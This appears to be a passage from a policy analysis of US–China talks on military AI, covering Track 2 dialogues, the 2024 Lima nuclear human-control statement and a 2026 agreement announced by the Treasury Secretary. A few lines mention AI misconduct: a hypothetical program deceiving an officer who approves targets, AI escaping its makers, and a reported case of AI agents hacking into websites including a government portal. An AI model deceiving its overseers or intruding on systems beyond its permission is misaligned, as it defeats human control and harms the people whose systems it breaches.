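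Under the recommendations, intelligence agencies would advise on how serious the risks are and use a national policy that would support counterterrorism. Governments may find this easier to accept than rules for their own weapons, since terrorists threaten all of them. Funding may also have encouraged the change of subject. The charity Founders Pledge says in its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) that its $200,000 grant to INHR focuses the talks on AI and biosecurity and on advanced AI.

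### Briefing the Pentagon

Before leaving for Thailand, the Americans discussed their plans with Pentagon officials from policy and emerging technology offices, whom they expected to meet again to report the results. The unnamed official also described a less formal method, in which former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues and hope that the Chinese participants do the same at home.

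Briefings like these let serving officials learn what Chinese experts might accept without meeting them, so the legal restrictions on contacts between the two militaries don't apply. They also let the Pentagon point out an unworkable draft rule before the Americans agree to it.

This knowledge can reach military planners through workshops such as one held at CNAS shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The audience included current Defense Department officials and serving senior officers, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. People who had recently attended a US–China Track 2 dialogue, which the charity does not identify, told the others what they thought China would and would not accept.

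The workshop discussed a CNAS draft on confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about accidents or declaring that armed autonomous craft will never fire first. According to the draft, a 2014 US–China memorandum on military encounters seems to define "military vessel" in a way that leaves out craft without crews. After a collision with a robot boat, the two navies might therefore disagree about whether existing rules applied. This gap was relevant to the role-play that followed, a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030, in which different groups assumed that different measures were already in place. Founders Pledge paid for part of this work and has an interest in presenting it well, but its account does show that people from a Track 2 dialogue were advising serving officers directly.

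There is no comparable account of Chinese participants briefing the PLA. The Brookings–Tsinghua organizers sent summaries to government departments they did not name, and Shanahan's colleague could only hope that the Chinese experts were talking to their own officials. Even in Washington, former officials can brief those in office but cannot make decisions for them. The participants credit such contacts with helping to put AI on the agenda of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit, but they have not identified a Pentagon test or purchase that changed after a briefing.

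### What if intelligence services are listening?

The unnamed official assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted to pass information on and a report sent directly through Chinese intelligence would deliver it faster. Shanahan said he understood the pessimism about such talks and went into each meeting with his "eyes wide open".

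This is a good answer for anything the Americans want Beijing to know. If they say the Pentagon tests its weapons repeatedly, an intelligence report may carry the message to people who would never read a white paper. But the officer who writes the report may present the remark as an attempt to deceive, and the Americans would have no chance to reply.

The answer is weaker for accidental disclosures. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that talks about advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or accidentally reveal capabilities. Discussions of testing carry some of this risk. For example, a retired officer who explains why testers should check for a particular failure may reveal that an American weapon once failed that way. The published practices are general enough to avoid the problem, but this also makes them less useful to an engineer.

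### Two other security channels

Chinese and European experts also worked through accident scenarios in four meetings during 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS hosted the series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and describes it in *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). In one scenario, an AI program that advises a military misidentifies civilian ships. The experts worried about poor training data and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to contact each other after such a mistake. The second scenario concerned AI weapons in a land war and whether to blame the designers, the operators or the people who supervise the decisions.

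The experts concluded that militaries should slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to give people time to judge, and that governments should exchange information about incidents quickly. The summary is much less specific than the 22 practices and does not cover who would investigate incidents. It lists participants from think tanks, international organizations, technology companies and universities, but none from armed forces. The organizers evidently saw this as a weakness, because they recommend inviting representatives of defense and foreign policy institutions as observers.

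The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs a security dialogue, separate from its talks on the digital economy, that has had direct contact with the Chinese military. The committee and the China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies organized the 15th annual round in Guizhou on 20–22 October 2025. Former officials and experts from both countries discussed Taiwan, the South China Sea, cybersecurity, maritime security and relations between the two militaries. The committee's summary does not list AI among the subjects.

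Afterwards the Americans went to Beijing, where they met a senior vice foreign minister, a Communist Party official responsible for foreign relations and representatives of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Shanahan's group had the detailed proposals on military AI, but no PLA institution is among the bodies that endorsed its later recommendations on biology. The National Committee's delegation could have raised military AI with the academy, but the committee has not said what they discussed or whether the academy sent serving officers.

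## The 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published the agreement as a single sentence. US diplomats and White House officials had discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts over the previous year, and the published participant lists include neither defense ministry. But the two presidents commanded their countries' nuclear forces, so unlike participants in the unofficial dialogues, they could order their militaries to comply.

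### The summit at Woodside, November 2023

On 15 November 2023, at Woodside, California, Biden and Xi first agreed to hold official talks on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. That sentence was the only result on AI, and it did not mention weapons.

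In a separate paragraph of the readout, the two leaders welcomed the return of high-level military contacts, including talks on defense policy, meetings on safety at sea and telephone calls between theater commanders. They did not ask for AI to be discussed through any of these channels.

Some observers had expected more. The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year* mentioned anticipated agreements to restrict AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) that the two sides might not be ready for a formal agreement, and they did not reach one at the meeting. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) afterwards called the result on AI "modest" and found the Chinese account vaguer than the American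 one.

Xi brought his chief of staff, Cai Qi, along with China's top diplomat, the head of the economic planning agency, the commerce minister and the ambassador to Washington. The South China Morning Post's list of Chinese officials, which may be incomplete, includes no one from the defense ministry.

### The Geneva meeting, May 2024

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Commerce Department also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was the Chinese co-chair, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

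The US and Chinese governments both named the same six civilian bodies on the Chinese side as Sheehan does, and neither mentioned a defense ministry from either country. Both accounts introduce the Chinese list with "including", so Beijing could have sent someone not listed, but there is no sign that it did.

Accounts of the talks differ on how much the governments expected. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a meeting of mid-level officials from which neither government expected tangible results. But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to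 US export controls. Both accounts may be true, since governments often lower expectations in public before a difficult meeting.

In their summaries of the meeting, the United States said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while China said it had protested against American restrictions, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its summary.

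Ryan Hass judged the talks "shambolic" for lack of preparation. The attendees' account supports his judgment. By that account, the Americans wanted to discuss losing control of AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss computer chips.

Better preparation, including an agreed agenda, might still not have been enough. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found talk of extreme risks from frontier AI rather abstract. Nuclear weapons were a more promising subject, because Chinese officials did not have to believe in runaway AI to want a person in charge of a launch.

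Earlier in May, a State Department official had urged China to match a 2022 American commitment to preserve human control over nuclear weapons, according to RSIS. American diplomats could make this request without a Chinese officer in Geneva, though one might have explained the obstacles to such a commitment.

### What the two governments published in Lima

Biden and Xi met again six months later, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) contains the American text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two texts the next morning. The main one was *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and a spokesperson added *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) about three and a half hours later.

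| Subject | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The presidents "stressed" a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same as the American wording |
| Other military AI | The leaders stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | The presidents stressed the need for "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
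| Risks of AI in general | The leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems" | Nothing | The presidents affirmed the need to "deal with risks of AI systems" |

The nuclear sentences in the US and Chinese readouts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials had settled the wording beforehand. China's support for the passage on other military AI is less clear, because its main readout omits it. The version of the readout that a Chinese newspaper printed on 18 November also leaves it out. An officer who relied on that version would not have learned that Xi had accepted any language on military uses of AI beyond nuclear weapons.

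The newspaper's text of the nuclear sentence can also be read in two ways. The official English version refers to human control over "the decision to use" the weapons, but the Chinese grammar allows a reading in which the two countries should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. That reading is broader, because using a weapon includes carrying out the order as well as giving it. Beijing's own translation makes the narrower reading more likely.

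Cai Qi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi attended with Xi, according to the main Chinese readout. None of the three texts lists a defense official among those present. The readouts include no mention of either president intending to turn the statement on nuclear weapons into an order. Both presidents praised the renewed contacts between their armed forces, but they did not ask military officers to discuss how to carry out the statement.

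### What the sentence covers

New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported an agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a fair reading because the surrounding passage is about AI, although the statement's sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention it.

The 2024 statement applies to the decision whether to use a nuclear weapon. An earlier pledge by the United States, Britain and France covered more of what happens before and after that decision. The three governments promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official for arms control, quoted the pledge in remarks reported by Breaking Defense.

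| Stage | What AI might do | Lima sentence | American, British and French pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether a signal from a satellite is a missile | Does not apply | Applies if the judgment is critical to informing the leader |
| Targeting advice | Rank targets and match weapons to them | Does not apply | Applies if the leader relies on the ranking |
| Decision aid | Summarize the situation and list possible responses | Does not apply while a person makes the choice | Applies if the summary is critical to the choice |
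| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Applies | Applies |
| Communications | Check and pass on the order | Does not apply | Applies, as part of executing the decision |

The earlier pledge is also vague, since a government can argue about which actions are "critical" and how closely a person must supervise them. But unlike the Lima sentence, it at least gives a rival grounds to ask about warning systems.

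### An AI aid that complies and still shapes the choice

Suppose a program checks satellite data for missile launches. During a crisis, the chance that an attack is under way at any one check is 1 in 10,000. The program detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. In a million checks, it would detect 99 of 100 real attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 99 in about 1,099, or about 9 percent.

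The president is woken at night and sees a screen that reads "detection accuracy: 99 percent". Below it are a countdown and three options, all nuclear strikes. He takes the figure to mean that missiles are almost certainly coming and chooses a strike.

His country has kept to the Lima sentence, because a person freely made the decision. Yet the program misled him about the danger, and the engineers who designed the screen left out the option of waiting for radar to confirm the attack. If the screen had shown "9 percent" and offered that option, he would probably have waited.

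Under the earlier pledge, a person would have to control the warning before it reached the president. An officer who understood false alarms could have corrected the figure, but one with only a few seconds to approve it could not have done much. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua team identified this weakness in many systems that supposedly keep a person in charge.

Governments have a reason to leave early warning out of a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, because warning times are short and software can search sensor data faster than people can. A well-tested program might also catch a false alarm that a tired officer missed. Banning AI from early warning could make some mistakes more likely, so a better rule would probably cover testing and what information the president is shown.

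### How much was new

Humans already decided on nuclear use in both countries. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried about the long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field.

The statement added no new limit for the United States, because Biden was repeating in Lima part of what his government had already promised. Paul Scharre, an AI expert at CNAS, noted in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) that Washington had pledged in 2022 always to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover) also mentions a US national security memorandum of October 2024 that dealt with AI and nuclear launches.

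The public promise was new for China. Scharre had pointed out in May 2024 that the Chinese military had made no pledge like the American one, and Sullivan said in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement together. China's long-standing promise not to use nuclear weapons first restricts when its leaders may use them, but it does not address the role of software in the decision.

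The promise also came while China was building more warheads. RSIS cites estimates by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of about 350 Chinese warheads in 2021, 410 in 2023 and 500 in January 2024, compared with 3,708 in the US arsenal. A larger force gives China's commanders more to manage in a crisis, and probably more reason to want software to help them.

People disagreed about how hard it was to get such a promise. Scharre called it "a low bar", and Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. But the United States had recently failed to get a similar promise from a larger group of countries. It put the pledge it shared with Britain and France in a February 2023 draft declaration on military AI, then removed it to keep it from becoming "a stumbling block", as Jenkins put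 it. She said many governments had welcomed the pledge but thought the subject needed much more discussion.

That declaration had 45 other signatories by November 2023, including close American allies. If some of the governments Washington consulted hesitated over "informing and executing", a sentence that covered only the decision itself was easier for China to accept. Neither government has said publicly whether this is why they dropped the broader wording.

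### Whether unofficial dialogues produced it

Participants have made several claims about the influence of unofficial talks. The most modest is the anonymous participant's claim in DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the 2023 summit's results without Track 2 dialogues.

The Biden administration was already interested in AI and hardly needed former officials to bring it to its attention. Biden said after the Woodside summit that almost every major leader he met wanted to discuss AI. His administration had just issued a sweeping executive order on AI and had spent nine months promoting international norms for its military use, according to Breaking Defense. The claim is more plausible for Beijing, where officials may have been warier of raising a new security subject with Xi, but no Chinese official has confirmed it. Even if the participant is right, the 2023 agreement did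 not mention nuclear weapons, so the claim explains why the governments talked but not what they agreed on in Lima.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has a stronger claim to have influenced the statement's sentence on nuclear weapons. Its two teams had publicly agreed on human control of the final decision before the Geneva meeting, and they had practiced discussing the subject. Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios, recalled in the Brookings webinar that her first one included AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready for it and found that it was.

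Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said he was proud that the presidents had "endorsed this principle", but did not say that they had taken it from the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, credited the progress on nuclear control to the common glossary that the teams had published in August 2024.

The American part of the principle probably did not originate in the dialogue. The United States made its pledge in 2022, before the glossary, when Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office, so he more likely brought the principle from the government into the dialogue. Any change the dialogue made to a government's position would therefore have been to China's.

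The wording provides some evidence that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue influenced the statement. Apart from the word "final", its text and the Lima sentence both refer to human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and neither covers the steps before and after that decision. The presidents therefore adopted something closer to the experts' version than to the broader American pledge. The Chinese team could also have passed the idea on, since it included academics from military universities and its organizers sent summaries to government departments. However, diplomats looking for the least demanding version could have arrived at the same words on their own.

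The order of events counts against a strong claim that the experts' agreement produced the statement. The Chinese experts had accepted the principle by the spring of 2024. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter said that China had since refused to join a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. If the reporter described that text correctly, the experts' agreement had not been enough to persuade Beijing. Asked what had changed, Sullivan would not speak for China, but said the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside.

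The form of the agreement may explain why China accepted it. Zhao told Breaking Defense in 2023 that Chinese diplomacy was still focused on countering American efforts to set standards, especially for military AI. With that aim, China would find it easier to issue a statement as an equal than to sign a text promoted by Washington and its allies. Zhao had also said that China often resisted the word "responsible" as politically charged, yet the Chinese spokesperson used it in Lima.

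American officials were also pressing China on the issue. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said before the 2023 summit that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China. The State Department publicly repeated the request six months later. The Lima meeting was probably Biden's last with Xi as president, which gave the White House a deadline and let Xi end on good terms while conceding little.

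The dialogue probably showed Chinese officials that their own security experts would accept the sentence, and it may have supplied some of the wording. But the two governments could have reached the statement without the dialogue, because there was official pressure to agree and agreeing required few concessions. Showing that the dialogue had a larger role would require Chinese records or testimony from a Chinese official who had used its reports.

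### After Lima

Biden had two months left in office when he made the statement. Asked whether Donald Trump's team would carry it out, Sullivan said he had received no assurances. In 2026 he recalled advising the incoming officials to continue the dialogue with China on AI, and said they "didn't seem particularly interested". Official contacts on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to a September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review.

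The administration's interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could break into computer systems. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials were discussing a channel for communicating about AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. People in the industry were advising the White House to seek limited deals with China and cited the nuclear statement as an example. It is unclear whether the Trump administration has formally reaffirmed the statement, apart from the wider understanding on military AI that the Treasury Secretary announced in 2026.

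Some accounts now describe the statement as broader than it was. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons", but neither government published such a promise. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to its wider networks, in which AI sorts information for commanders. A Chinese official who believed the newspaper's version could therefore accuse the United States of breaking its word, while American officials could truthfully reply that a person still decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

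It is also unclear whether either military has done anything to carry out the statement, and any order would probably be secret. The presidents spoke of the need to "maintain" human control, so a military that already left the decision to a person could comply without changing anything. Evidence that the statement had an effect would need to be more specific, such as a new rule against automatic launch or a change in how the PLA tests its warning software.

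Sullivan described the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished it from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. The agreement is also harder to verify than a limit on weapons. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot see whether a person or a program would order a launch. Inspectors would have to examine the systems that each government guards most closely, and the two presidents did not provide for any inspection.

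The statement carries more weight than any of the unofficial texts because it has the presidents' authority, and it deals openly with a military matter. But it exists only in each government's own summary. There is no signed document for a legislature to ratify, and Breaking Defense noted that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting a binding limit of this kind without Congress. The statement also leaves out intelligence services, whose analysts help a leader judge whether a warning is real.

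## The 2026 US–China agreement on military AI, announced by the Treasury Secretary

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a rule for military AI. He said humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The rule would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The announcement followed a year in which trade officials had run the two governments' talks on AI while military officers met separately.

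### How AI became a subject for trade officials

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman who announced this, did not say which ministries would take part. World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* notes that the two governments had held no such talks since the Geneva meeting two years earlier. Bessent said at the time that he wanted best practices that would keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. The IDAIS scientists had made the same danger the topic of their London meeting in April.

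Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went to Beijing with Trump. No US president had brought a Pentagon chief on such a trip since the two countries normalized relations in the 1970s, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). It is unclear whether Hegseth took part in the discussion of AI.

In September, economic officials took charge of AI talks between the two countries. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the trade talks, and their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to China's Commerce Ministry, they held the first AI dialogue during this eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A later ministry statement placed the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). *U.S. and China agree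 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the meetings to press for a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents.

Trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, which gives this arrangement an advantage over the Geneva talks. Foreign ministry and White House officials led those talks, which were never repeated. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But Bessent has no authority over the Pentagon, and He Lifeng belongs to the State Council, which does not command China's armed forces.

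Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, made the dialogue and the incident channel official. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both report these results and a further session in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

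The choice of term would matter if officials wrote a rule for weapons. Trump uses "SI" for all AI, but researchers and company executives usually mean AI far more capable than a human. An air force bound by a rule about "super intelligence" could argue that the rule doesn't cover its target-recognition program. The Chinese term would leave less room for that argument.

At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit therefore assigned AI incidents and military crises to different officials, although an accident with a military AI system would be both.

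| Step in 2026 | American side | Chinese side | Defense officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | Trump; agencies in the AI discussion unclear | Xi; ministries in the AI discussion unclear | Hegseth traveled with Trump, but his part in the AI discussion is unclear |
| Trade consultations, New York and Washington, 20–23 September | Treasury, under Bessent; other agencies unclear | Vice Premier He Lifeng; the Commerce Ministry announced the results | None reported |
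| Washington summit, 23–25 September | Trump; agencies in the AI discussion unclear | Xi; ministries in the AI discussion unclear | Unclear |
| Shenzhen summit, 19 November | Trump, with the Treasury and State secretaries beside him | Xi; other officials unclear | None reported |

The governments have published little about attendance, as the table shows. A Pentagon official could have accompanied Bessent in New York, or a Chinese officer could have accompanied He. If so, neither government mentioned it, although both publicized their other military contacts.

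On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two countries to use the next session to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump had taken a harder line after the September summit, when he told reporters that the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Negotiators can reconcile the two positions if they exchange test procedures and keep the models secret. Colin Kahl of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had suggested a similar exchange for weapons, but Bessent was talking about commercial models.

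### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat on either side of Trump at the start, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. This put Bessent in a good position to hear what the presidents agreed.

Treasury Secretary Bessent described the agreement in three ways during one interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Explaining why the agreement would not hold back American companies, he said that "no major military operation should be launched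 without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision that AI makes, while the last covers only the launch of a major operation.

Trump was vaguer. At a White House press conference the same day, he said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump did not mention military decisions in the remarks that Frudd reports. Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked the White House about the agreement and had received no answer by publication.

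The Chinese account is even vaguer about armed forces. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The foreign ministry's report on the meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

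A weapon can satisfy Xi's phrase and fail Bessent's, or the reverse, though the two sound similar. A swarm of drones that picks its own targets and does exactly what its commander wanted is under human control, even though no person helped choose the targets. An officer who approves each target on the advice of a program that is deceiving him is involved but not in control. Xi may have meant the danger that AI escapes its makers, which is a different matter from who approves a strike.

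Beijing's silence does not prove that Bessent invented the agreement, because China's main account of the Lima meeting also left out words on military AI that a spokesperson then published. But Bessent was presenting the agreement as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, which gave him a reason to make a general exchange sound like a commitment. Most likely, the presidents agreed on the idea in conversation, but nobody drafted a sentence for both governments to publish, as somebody evidently had for the Lima meeting.

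Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that day. Bessent said the leaders had discussed nuclear weapons. The meeting was an opportunity to bring Russia into the 2024 statement, as Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua team had recommended in June. But a three-way declaration on nuclear weapons would do this only if it covered human control over the decision to use them. A promise to avoid nuclear war or discuss warhead numbers would not affect the software in a warning center. It is unclear whether the three presidents discussed AI in nuclear command and control.

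### What counts as "involved" and "major"

Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

Suppose an air force plans to attack 300 targets over two days. If an officer studies the evidence for each target and can refuse any of them, he is clearly involved. If software detects an incoming missile and orders the whole attack by itself, nobody is involved. The difficult cases lie in between. A general might approve the operation on Monday morning and let the software choose all 300 targets. Or an officer might approve every target but spend only five seconds on each, finishing the list in 25 minutes and checking almost nothing.

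Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said that there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. The officials who now run the AI dialogue could borrow cases from the experts who role-played the death of a pilot and those who wrote crisis scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

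"Major" has clear examples too. A missile attack on a rival's main naval port is a major action. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly, and few people would call one such shot a major action. But a robot boat on patrol might wrongly identify a small vessel as hostile and sink it, killing two coast guard sailors. The navy that owns the boat would probably call this a minor accident, while the sailors' government might call it an act of war.

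A commander has to decide before a patrol whether a person must approve each shot, but often learns only afterwards how serious a shot was. Negotiators could avoid this problem by basing the rule on the target instead of on scale. For example, they could require a person to approve any attack on another country's crewed ship or aircraft. Kahl had proposed a similar rule for peacetime encounters.

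Bessent's three versions give different answers to these cases:

| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | AI not autonomous in "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer studies and approves each of 300 targets | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A general approves the operation once and software picks the targets | Probably forbidden | Depends on whether one approval is enough | Allowed |
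| A ship's gun automatically shoots down a missile | Forbidden, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Allowed | Allowed |
| A robot boat sinks a coast guard vessel by mistake | Forbidden | Depends on whether two deaths are "major" | Probably allowed, since nobody launched an operation |

If the first version is the real agreement, both navies would have to rethink defenses that protect their crews. Neither president seems likely to have intended this. The third version is the easiest to accept, and it would allow almost everything that armed forces are now trying to automate.

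The two countries would also have to agree on what "autonomous" means, a question on which the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries differ.

### What the two militaries discussed in the same month

Officers and defense officials from the two countries met twice in November. The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia "Xanthe" Karras, who handles China in the Pentagon's policy office, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation led the Chinese side, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

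UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, while Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. The group had certainly met by 2020, when the two governments sent a wider range of people. South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* lists the Pentagon's Joint Staff and the Indo-Pacific Command on the US side, and the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department and the PLA's Southern Theatre Command on the Chinese side. Officials from these bodies run operations, so they could put a new AI rule into practice more directly than a liaison office.

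The Pentagon said participants in November 2026 discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to exchange information quickly. A Chinese defense ministry spokesman said they discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation. Neither mentioned AI. The September consensus did include the AI incident channel, so someone may have raised it, but there is no evidence of this.

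The other meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, under a maritime agreement that the two defense ministers signed in 1998. The Americans came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces, the Coast Guard and the Pentagon's policy office, while China did not disclose its participants, according to United Daily News' *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026). US commanders described the talks as operator-to-operator, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

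The two sides reviewed their rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air, discussed how to improve safety and set the agenda for their 2027 working group meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). AI is not on this list, nor was it among the topics China's navy gave for an earlier session in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, in Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026). The Shanghai meeting began the day before the presidents met and ended on the day of Bessent's interview, so the officers are unlikely to have planned to discuss an agreement that had not yet been announced.

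Yet part of Bessent's rule would be easiest to apply in this forum. The encounter rules that the officers review annually seem to omit uncrewed craft, as a CNAS draft pointed out. Without waiting for the Treasury to define "major", naval officers could decide that an uncrewed boat counts as a military vessel and that a person must approve its use of weapons near the other navy. This might be on the 2027 agenda, which neither side has published.

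Beijing can break off military talks in a dispute, as it did with the maritime meetings between August 2022 and April 2024. Military contacts have since become more frequent. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, met the head of China's Eastern Theater Command in Canada in August 2026. United Daily News mentions Hong Kong press reports that Hegseth and Paparo may soon visit China, but a Chinese spokesman did not confirm them.

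### AI agents inside the other country's military networks

The incident channel is the most practical result of 2026, but the governments have published little about how it would work. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would qualify. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked AFP whether a stolen model, a computer intrusion that uses AI or a market crash would count.

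Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject for the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

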